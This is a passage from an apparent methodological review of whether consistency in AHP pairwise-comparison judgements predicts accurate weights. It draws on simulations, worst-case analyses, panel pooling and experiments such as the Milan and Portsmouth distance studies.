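A range of likely errors is more informative than a pass or a fail, but it is easy to misread. Kazibudzki treats the order of the weights 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05 as safe at the same level of inconsistency, but moving 0.125 from the first weight to the second makes them equal, with a mean absolute error of only 0.083. The average error over all the items can be small even when the errors in the two that matter most for the decision are large.

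### How the assumed errors produce the link

The results of such a study depend largely on how it simulates errors. Under the model of independent judgement errors, an expert's GCI and the error in the weights both rise with σ, so if the simulated experts differ in σ, the less consistent ones will be less accurate on average. If they all have the same σ and their errors are normally distributed, consistency and accuracy are unrelated.

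In the standard design, the simulated expert triples one answer every time, which always creates a contradiction in an otherwise correct matrix. Unlike expert C, who misjudges plot 1, the simulated expert never misjudges an item in a way that affects all the answers about it. Fedrizzi and Ferrari credit Temesi with distinguishing a consistent matrix from an error-free one. In this design, a matrix can be consistent but wrong only through rounding or coincidence.

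Saaty's scale accounts for part of the link between consistency and accuracy. If the program draws weights uniformly and normalises them, about one pair in nine has a true ratio above 9. The scale caps these ratios at 9, which usually both creates contradictions and distorts the weights. The scale also caps real experts' judgements, and the resulting contradictions do not reflect how careful the experts are.

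The error model gives a rough idea of how much the missing kind of error matters. Suppose one expert has a σ of 0.4 and another has a σ of 0.6. The table shows how often the expert with the lower GCI also has the more accurate weights, judged by the squared errors in all the log ratios. In the last column, each expert also misjudges each item by a fixed factor whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.3.

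| Items | Independent noise only | Noise and fixed errors about items |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61% | 55% |
| 5 | 68% | 57% |
| 9 | 85% | 60% |

Guessing would be right half the time. When noise is the only source of error, a larger matrix makes the comparison much more reliable, as in Kazibudzki's results. When experts also have fixed misconceptions about items, extra questions help far less, because they provide more information about the noise but none about the misconceptions.

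Greater consistency can even go with lower accuracy. In an earlier example, the expert with a σ of 0.3 had larger misconceptions about the items than the one with a σ of 0.9. With five items, the more consistent of the two is also the more accurate only about 40 per cent of the time.

The assumed size of the errors also matters more than their exact distribution. Starczewski (2016) found that the family of distributions only slightly affected the errors in the weights, while the parameters affected them much more. The size of the errors also made a large difference in Kazibudzki's other simulations, which cover whole AHP hierarchies with criteria and alternatives. When an answer could be multiplied by anything from 0.01 to 1.99, the mean relative error was between 0.29 and 0.45 for the eigenvector and the row geometric mean. A factor of 0.01 turns an answer of 9 into 0.09, which rounds to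 1/9 and reverses an extreme preference. With factors between about 0.17 and 5.6, which are as likely to raise an answer as to lower it, the error was at most 0.15 for both methods.

In each of those settings, the two methods differed by less than 0.02. Kazibudzki reports that the row geometric mean ranks items significantly better than the eigenvector, but the significance test treats the difference between two correlations as if it were a correlation. The choice of method seems to matter much less than the size of the experts' errors.

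### From one expert to a panel

Most of these studies concern a single matrix. Aull-Hyde, Erdogan and Duke varied the panel size, but they measured the consistency of the pooled matrix, not the accuracy of its weights. The 2012 competence simulation by Tsyganok and colleagues compared two sets of pooled weights with each other rather than with the true weights.

The variance formula can fill part of this gap. For five items, the typical error factors in the pooled weights are:

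| σ of each expert | 1 expert | 10 experts | 50 experts | 50 experts with a shared bias of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.22 |

Halving every expert's σ has the same effect as making the panel four times as large. Reducing σ from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the typical error from 77 per cent to 21 per cent for one expert, but only from 8 per cent to 3 per cent for fifty. If the experts share a bias, reducing σ makes almost no difference to the error.

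The CI of the pooled matrix can't exceed that of the panel's least consistent member. Averaging the judgements also reduces the errors in the weights. An analyst who, to be cautious, applies the error range for that member's inconsistency to the group's weights ignores this second effect.

Suppose every member has a σ of 0.5 and compares five items. In a panel of ten, the least consistent member will typically have a GCI of about 0.49, which gives an estimated error factor of 1.56. In a panel of fifty, the least consistent member will typically have a GCI of about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 1.68. The actual error factor of the pooled weights is 1.11 for ten members and 1.05 for fifty. The method's error estimate therefore rises as the panel grows, even though the pooled weights become more accurate.

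Judging a panel by its least consistent member isn't reliably cautious either. If every member answers like expert C, the least consistent member has a CR of 0, and the analyst would expect almost no error. Yet the pooled weights still overstate the size of plot 1 relative to the other plots by a factor of two. This method overstates the effect of independent noise and misses shared bias.

### Worst cases and average cases

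Tsyganok (2010), in *Investigation of the aggregation effectiveness of expert estimates*, compares ways of deriving weights by the largest error each could produce. *Comparing Efficiency of Expert Data Aggregation Methods* (Kadenko and Tsyganok, 2019) describes the procedure, the same kind of search that Tsyganok and colleagues used for their 2024 consistency thresholds. Every answer is too high or too low by the same percentage δ, and a genetic algorithm looks for the combination of high and low answers that pushes any one weight furthest from its true value. The analyst repeats the search for different values of δ and sets of true weights, such as equal weights or a geometric progression.

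The weighted combinatorial method, which favours spanning trees that fit the expert's other answers, had the smallest worst-case error. It did better than the row geometric mean, which is equivalent to the ordinary combinatorial method. Kadenko and Tsyganok note that the simulations cover only individual experts, mostly on an additive scale, where answers are differences instead of ratios. They expect ratio scales to behave similarly, since logarithms turn ratios into differences, but leave tests with groups for later. A genetic search can also miss the true maximum.

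In *An update on combinatorial method for aggregation of expert judgments in AHP*, Kadenko, Tsyganok and colleagues (2021) suggest favouring spanning trees with short chains of comparisons, because worst-case errors build up along a chain. Suppose each answer is 20 per cent too high or too low, whichever makes the final error larger. If a chain of four comparisons links two items, the derived ratio is 1.2²/0.8² = 2.25 times the true one. With two comparisons, it is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times.

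To see how this differs from an average-case study, suppose every answer is too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Let s be the logarithm of that factor. The row geometric mean counts the direct answer twice and each two-step estimate once, so if every error pushes the ratio of two items the same way, the logarithm of the ratio is wrong by

(1/n) × [2s + 2(n − 2)s] = 2s(n − 1)/n

If the directions are random, the typical error for m experts is s × √(2/(nm)). The resulting error factors are:

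| Panel | Worst case | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 expert, 5 items | 1.91 | 1.29 |
| 1 expert, 9 items | 2.06 | 1.21 |
| 10 experts, 5 items | 1.91 | 1.08 |
| 10 experts, 9 items | 2.06 | 1.06 |

Adding experts doesn't improve the worst case, because they could all make the same errors. Adding items makes it slightly worse, because there are more indirect estimates that could be wrong in the same direction. In the typical case, adding either experts or items helps.

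Worst-case studies tend to favour improving consistency because it limits the largest possible error. In a perfectly consistent matrix, the derived ratio equals the expert's direct answer, which is off by at most a factor of 1.5. For five items, requiring perfect consistency therefore lowers the worst-case error from a factor of 1.91 to 1.50. In an average-case study of equally skilled experts with normally distributed errors, the same requirement gains nothing and shrinks the panel, which is why such studies tend to favour larger panels. The 2024 thresholds rest on a worst-case search, so they can't become more lenient as a panel grows.

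The worst case is very unlikely if errors are independent. With five items, seven answers affect the ratio of any two items, and the chance that all seven errors push it the same way is 1 in 64 for one expert. For ten experts, it is less than one in a hundred billion billion. A worst-case study is more relevant when the experts share a source of error or may be colluding. But requiring consistency offers limited protection then because, as Kadenko and colleagues acknowledge, experts can "make consistent mistakes".

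A better worst case also doesn't guarantee better results in practice. Kadenko and Tsyganok applied the ordinary and weighted methods to the answers of all 816 possible groups of three drawn from 18 people, who had compared seven figures by the number of coloured pixels in each. The average relative error was 12.7 per cent with the ordinary method and 13.0 per cent with the weighted one, and the largest errors were 38.0 and 38.4 per cent.

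Kadenko and Tsyganok explain that weighting tends to help when most of the comparisons are accurate. When most are inaccurate but consistent and compatible with one another, the result shifts towards them. Kadenko and Tsyganok conclude that simulation is the fairer way to test the two methods, because the accuracy of real answers depends on the experts, not the calculation. But a simulation of a single expert cannot include a mistaken majority.

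## What experiments with people show

Simulated experts make only the errors a programmer gives them. Experiments with real people can show how badly people contradict themselves, and whether removing the contradictions brings their weights closer to the truth. Most participants so far have been students judging things like cars, colours and distances, so the results may not hold for qualified experts.

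### How much people contradict themselves

In *On the Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparisons*, Mazurek and Perzina (2017) asked people who knew AHP, but not the experiment's real purpose, to compare three to seven objects. Only 3 per cent of the matrices were fully consistent, and 36 per cent had a consistency ratio (CR) above 0.10.

Of the matrices, 64 per cent passed Saaty's limit. Bose's simulated experts passed far less often, so they were much noisier than these people. If everyone had compared five items with the same σ, that pass rate would imply a σ of about 0.58, or a typical error factor of 1.8.

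The kind of question makes a large difference. Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues, in *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices*, gave 227 students in Budapest two tasks. In one, the students said how much more they liked one summer house than another. In the other, they judged how much larger one country was than another on an imaginary map. Each comparison had its own page in a booklet, and the students could not turn back to look at earlier answers. The table shows the average CR, with the error factor that it implies under the error model:

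| Items | CR, houses | Error factor, houses | CR, countries | Error factor, countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.091 | 1.8 | 0.007 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 0.103 | 1.9 | 0.008 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 0.126 | 2.0 | 0.014 | 1.25 |

The students were about ten times as inconsistent about houses as about countries, measured by CR. Some of the gap may come from the scale, because students could answer 1.3 for countries but had to use Saaty's scale for houses, which has nothing between 1 and 2. But rounding alone is unlikely to produce error factors close to 2. People seem to judge how much they like something much less precisely than how large it looks, and most AHP panels judge importance, which is closer to judging liking than to judging size.

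Rutka and Smarzewski's strict limit of 0.1 on Koczkodaj's K would exclude the average student from a panel, even one that only compared areas on a map. Students' answers about countries were careful, yet their average K was 0.29 for four countries and 0.56 for eight. For houses, the averages were 0.63 and 0.88.

Studies disagree about whether people become less consistent as the number of items grows. CR rose with size in both Budapest tasks, while Mazurek and Perzina found no effect and suggested that the redundant comparisons correct inconsistent judgements. The error model explains the lack of effect more simply: if σ stays the same, the expected CI and the random index grow in almost the same proportion, so CR hardly changes. In this model, a rising CR means that individual answers are getting noisier. Fatigue could explain this in Budapest, since eight items require 28 comparisons and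 four require only six. The order of the questions had no detectable effect.

Real judgements can also be used to check simulations. Szádoczki, Bozóki and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental approach*, asked people to compare six colours by how much they liked them, and analysed 301 complete matrices. They deleted answers in every pattern that still linked all the colours, and found which patterns gave weights closest to those from all 15 answers. The best pattern with five comparisons was a star, in which one colour is compared with each of the others, and the best with six was a ring. Both had also been best in earlier simulations. For larger numbers of comparisons, the best pattern in the experiment had ranked first or second in the simulations.

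This suggests that the simulated errors resemble real ones closely enough to be used in deciding which questions to skip. The experiment did not test accuracy, because a colour preference has no true value. The benchmark was each person's own complete matrix, so any misjudgement present in all of a person's answers would have affected both sets of weights.

### How the form of the answer changes the result

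Some contradictions come from the way the analyst asks for a judgement. Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, in *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, asked 120 architecture students in Naples to choose a university. They divided the students into four groups of 30, each with its own format:

- a ratio, using any positive number
- a ratio on Saaty's scale
- a difference, using any number
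- a degree of preference between 0 and 1

The students who stated differences were the least coherent.

Part of this result may come from converting the formats to a common unit. Cavallo and colleagues treat a difference of d as equivalent to a ratio of e^d. Suppose a student says that item 1 exceeds item 2 by 2, item 2 exceeds item 3 by 3, and item 1 exceeds item 3 by 3. These answers are off by 2, which counts as a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the student thinks of a difference of 1 as "one and a half times as good", the same answers are off by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. The experiment is a reason to be careful with differences, but it doesn't show that people who use them think less clearly.

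Many AHP questionnaires ask for answers in words, which software converts to numbers. On Saaty's scale, "weakly" more important becomes 3, "strongly" becomes 5 and "absolutely" becomes 9. Cavallo and Ishizaka (2022), in *Evaluating scales for pairwise comparisons*, tested this conversion on 66 students, who compared cities by their distance from Naples. The students could see the distances on a map while they answered, so the experiment tested how they translated known ratios into words. Cavallo and Ishizaka discarded the answers of 14 students who put cities in the wrong order or contradicted their own ranking.

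For the remaining 52, they compared the true ratios with the numbers that eight scales assign to the students' words. The inverse linear scale did best overall. It converts grade x to 9/(10 − x), so "weakly" becomes 1.29, "strongly" becomes 1.8 and "absolutely" stays at 9. The table gives the average error factors for Saaty's scale and the inverse linear one. The last column shows the error from ignoring the answers and treating all the cities as equally distant.

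| Cities in | Saaty's scale | Inverse linear scale | All cities equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campania | 2.14 | 1.20 | 1.46 |
| Italy | 2.77 | 1.41 | 1.82 |
| Europe | 2.27 | 1.80 | 3.03 |

For the cities in Campania and in Italy, Saaty's conversion was worse than having no answers, because it exaggerates small ratios. Benevento is 53 kilometres from Naples and Caserta is 25, so the ratio is 2.1, but the conversion turns a student's reasonable answer that Benevento is "weakly farther" into a 3. The conversion does better for Europe, where the true ratios go up to 12.

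*An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements* reports similar results from participants who compared the areas of figures in words and adjusted the heights of bars on a display to show what ratio a phrase meant to them. The meaning of a phrase varied from person to person and with the set of things being compared. Other scales gave more accurate estimates than the usual one and made the comparisons more consistent. The numbers that best matched people's direct scores were also small in the colour experiment, where liking a colour "much more" corresponded to a ratio of only 2.

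A poor conversion from words to numbers biases panel members' judgements in the same way. If the software turns "strongly" into 5 when most people mean about 2, adding members won't correct the bias. Neither will asking inconsistent members to reconsider, because they chose the right word.

### Judgements with measurable answers

People who answer in numbers can make the opposite mistake and understate large ratios. In *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri asked 69 economics students to compare five Italian cities by their distance from Milan, using whole numbers from 1 to 9, and paid them according to their accuracy. The largest true ratio was 7.1, between Palermo and Turin, so every true ratio fell within the scale.

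To separate random error from systematic distortion, they added a term to the usual model:

ln a_ij = z + βz³ + ε_ij, where z = θ_i − θ_j

With β = 0, this is the ordinary error model. With a negative β, the expert understates ratios, and the understatement grows quickly as the ratios get larger. Bernasconi and colleagues estimated β separately for each of the 69 students, and the answers of 47 departed significantly from the ordinary model. Most students understated the ratios, and only four tended to overstate them.

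A student who makes no random errors can still give inconsistent answers. If β is −0.05, for example, the student judges Palermo to be 4.9 times as far away as Turin, when the correct ratio is 7.1, and 3.23 times as far away as Venice, when the correct ratio is 3.6. The student also judges Venice to be 1.96 times as far away as Turin, which is nearly correct. The last two answers imply that Palermo is 3.23 × 1.96 = 6.3 times as far away as Turin, but the student's direct answer is 4.9.

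Bernasconi and colleagues conclude that this kind of distortion affected the students' answers more than random error did, and that it caused most of their inconsistency. The second conclusion needs some caution because the model estimates four independent weights and β from only ten answers per student, and an extra term always absorbs some of the noise. But random noise would have made about as many students overstate the ratios as understate them, and the students did not split that evenly.

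A distortion that most people share is a serious problem for pooling. If all 69 students had a β of −0.05 and a σ of 0.5, random error would shift the pooled ratio between two cities by only about 4 per cent, but the distortion would put Palermo at 5.6 times the distance of Turin, which is 22 per cent too low. The distortion would be hard to detect from the pooled matrix, because by itself it produces a CR of about 0.002.

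Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri later studied groups directly in *Empirical properties of group preference aggregation methods employed in AHP* (2013). In their experimental data, cognitive distortions disturbed group judgements more than random errors did, as the variance formula predicts for any sizeable panel.

They propose correcting the distortion instead of demanding consistency. An analyst can estimate each person's β and adjust the answers, or warn people beforehand that they are likely to understate large ratios. This warning is more specific than a request for consistency and targets an error that many panel members make.

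Ishizaka and Antoniades, in *Are inconsistent decision better?*, report results for 62 participants in a Portsmouth experiment who judged how close five British cities are to Portsmouth. One participant's weight for a city was off by 0.047 on average. Averaging the participants' weights first reduces the error to 0.022 and puts the five cities in the right order.

If the participants' errors had been independent, the error would have fallen much further, to less than a fifth of the individual level in a group of this size. Most of the remaining error was therefore shared by the participants. They judged Southampton, the nearest city, to be about nine times as close as Edinburgh, when the true ratio is about 21. Saaty's scale can't express a ratio of 21 directly, and the participants may also have understated large ratios, as the students in the Milan experiment did.

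### Automatic repair

Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, tested whether people are happier with a ranking after an algorithm has removed their contradictions. Eighteen graduate students compared five compact cars, overall and by appearance. The algorithm then removed any intransitivities, such as preferring car A to car B, B to C, and C to A. Most of the students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences better, and Linares concludes that the effort of removing intransitivities may not be justified.

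The experiment had only 18 participants, so a majority could be as few as ten, and "not better" includes people who noticed no difference. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the algorithm could not identify which answer was the mistake.

The students never had a chance to reconsider, so the result provides little evidence about dialogue. Linares therefore suggested repeating the experiment but improving consistency through interaction with the decision-maker, as Saaty had originally proposed.

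### When people revise their own answers

The Portsmouth experiment was a response to that suggestion. Participants did the city comparison and also compared five ways of travelling to Gatwick airport. If a participant's CR was above 0.10, the software pointed to the answer that fitted worst with the derived weights. The participant could change that answer or keep it. If they kept it, the software moved on to the next worst. The process ended when CR fell below 0.10 or the participant had considered every answer. Separately, a goal-programming algorithm repaired the original answers without the participants' input.

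Revision improved consistency for everyone who made changes, 34 people in the distance task and 39 in the travel task. Its effect on accuracy was tiny. The table gives the average weights for the distance task:

| City | True weight | Original answers | After revision | After automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southampton | 0.471 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.338 |
| London | 0.267 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.267 |
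| Cardiff | 0.162 | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.226 |
| Liverpool | 0.078 | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.101 |
| Edinburgh | 0.022 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.068 |
| Average error of one participant | | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.070 |
| Error of the averaged weights | | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.053 |

Revision reduced the average participant's error by about 3 per cent but did not reduce the group's error. Ishizaka and Antoniades call trying to reduce inconsistency this way questionable.

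Automatic repair improved CR but made the weights less accurate, increasing the average participant's error by half and more than doubling the group's. The participants had already understated the difference between near and distant cities, and the algorithm pulled the weights even closer together. Southampton's weight, for example, fell from nine times Edinburgh's to five times.

The participants also chose which of the three rankings represented them best, without knowing how each had been produced. In the travel task, 13 chose the revised ranking, 14 the automatic one and 12 the original. This nearly even split gives little support to the idea that people generally dislike repaired rankings. In the distance task, 18 chose the revised ranking, 12 the original and only four the automatic one. The preference for the revised ranking over the original is not statistically significant.

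Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive inconsistency correction*, had earlier reported results for the first 31 participants. The original weights were closest to the true distances for 20 of them, the revised weights for nine and the automatic ones for two. These counts are not strong evidence that revision does harm, because 13 of the 31 had revised nothing in the distance task. If all 13 are among the 20, the revised weights were closest for nine of the 18 people who did revise, and the original weights for seven. In a count from the later presentation, also of 31 people, the original weights were closest for 18, the revised for six and the automatic for seven. The average errors are a better guide than either count, and they show almost no effect.

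Revision may have helped so little because people who don't know how far away Cardiff is can't learn it from a warning that two of their answers conflict. They can make the answers consistent, but they have no new information to make them more accurate. Revision should help more when people know the answer but have mistyped it or reversed the comparison. One distance task can't show how often qualified experts make such slips, so the result is stronger evidence against revising just to lower the CR than against checking for mistakes.

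### Telling people to be consistent

A general instruction to be consistent seems to work even less well than pointing to a particular answer. In *The effect of trial repetition and problem size on the consistency*, Bureš, Ponce and colleagues (2019) asked students in the Czech Republic to compare criteria for choosing a car, such as price, colour and fuel consumption. In each of three rounds, the students completed eight matrices, with three to ten criteria. Before the second round, the researchers explained inconsistency and asked the students to minimise it. They analysed data from the 107 of 198 enrolled students who completed everything correctly.

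From the first round to the third, average CI fell by about 0.17 standard deviations for matrices with three to five criteria and rose by about 0.18 for those with six to ten. For ten criteria alone, it rose by 0.31. CI did not clearly improve further in the third round, even for the small matrices.

Bureš and colleagues suspect that Saaty's scale is too coarse to separate so many criteria, but fatigue is at least as likely an explanation. The eight matrices contain 164 comparisons, so each student made 492 in total, without payment. The researchers also presented the criteria in a new random order each time and gave no feedback on which answers conflicted, so students told to avoid contradictions had to find them unaided among as many as 45 comparisons.

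The experiment did not measure accuracy, but it suggests that an analyst who wants experts to review their answers should ask them soon after each matrix, show them the specific conflict, and keep the number of items small. Sending back the whole questionnaire may make their answers less consistent.

### When people see a suggested answer

Unlike a consistency warning, feedback in a Delphi panel shows members what the rest of the group thinks. Two experiments summarised by Cavallo and Ishizaka show how strongly seeing a result can influence people, although the result came from a calculation and not from a panel. In 1990 Keeney and colleagues asked people to rank options directly, then calculated a ranking by multi-attribute utility, another decision method. When the participants ranked the options again, 80 per cent changed their original ranking, mostly towards the calculated one. In 2011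 Ishizaka and colleagues found that people who changed their ranking after seeing the AHP result did so in line with it.

In both experiments the calculation used the participants' own judgements, so following it could have been reasonable. It may have reminded them of criteria they had neglected. But the options had no known correct order, so the experiments don't show whether the result participants moved towards was right.

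Testing whether Delphi feedback improves accuracy requires items with known values. The test should measure the error of the pooled weights, since the average error of individual members can fall just because they have moved closer together. Suppose the true ratio is 4 and two experts answer 3 and 12, giving a geometric mean of 6. After seeing this mean, each expert moves halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale, to 4.2 and 8.5. Both answers are now closer to 4, but their geometric mean is still 6.

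| | Expert who said 3 | Expert who said 12 | Pooled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Error factor | 1.33 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| After feedback | 4.2 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Error factor | 1.06 | 2.12 | 1.50 |

Both experts are now closer to the truth, but the panel's answer is exactly as wrong as before. A report that "the experts became more accurate after feedback" would be correct but of no use to an organisation that acts on the pooled answer. The Portsmouth results show a similar pattern on a very small scale. The average individual error fell slightly and the group's error did not, although those participants never saw one another's answers.

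### Leaving out the inconsistent members

An organisation can easily calculate its panel's weights twice, once with everyone and once without the members who exceed the CR limit. The difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the weights would change by chance.

Suppose 20 equally skilled experts compare five items with a σ of 0.6. If they fail Saaty's limit at the rate that Mazurek and Perzina observed, about seven of them will drop out. Let v be the variance of one expert's log ratio, which is 2σ²/n, or 0.144. The variance of the difference between the two pooled results is

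v × (1/13 − 1/20) = 0.0039

Leaving out the excluded experts will therefore typically change the pooled ratios by about 6 per cent, even though these experts are just as accurate as the others. In the Serbian drought panel, only five of 12 experts met the limit. With seven items and the same σ, leaving out the other seven experts would typically change the ratios by about 12 per cent.

A change of this size is not evidence that the inconsistent members were distorting the result. A much larger change would suggest that they differ systematically from the rest, perhaps because they misunderstood the scale or belong to a group with different views. To tell which set of weights is better, the organisation would still need to know the true values of at least some items.

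### Whether consistent people are more accurate

The most direct test of a consistency limit would compare how accurately people who pass and people who fail answer the same questions. The published analyses of the Milan and Portsmouth experiments don't make this comparison. The Milan analysis separates random error from distortion within each student's answers, and the Portsmouth analysis compares the same people's weights before and after revision. The Portsmouth results show that making people more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, but not whether people who are consistent without being asked tend to know more.

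Such a test needs more participants than most of these experiments had. In the earlier comparison of two experts with fixed misconceptions about five items, the more consistent expert had the more accurate weights only 57 per cent of the time. An experiment would need about 400 independent pairs of people to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this from 50 per cent at the usual significance level. With nine items, the more consistent expert was more accurate 60 per cent of the time, so about 200 pairs would be enough. A study of 30 or 60 people could easily find no relationship even if consistency were a useful sign of accuracy.

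None of the experiments described here tested experts on items from their own field with known answers. Expertise could make consistency a better or worse guide to accuracy. Experts may have fewer misconceptions, in which case noise would account for more of their error. Or they may share a theory that makes their answers consistent whether or not it is correct.

An organisation could run the test on material it already has. For example, a panel of engineers could compare completed projects by cost without seeing the final accounts. The organiser would record each engineer's original answers, then ask a random half of the panel to review their contradictions. The organiser could then check against the accounts whether the consistent engineers were more accurate and whether the review improved the pooled weights.
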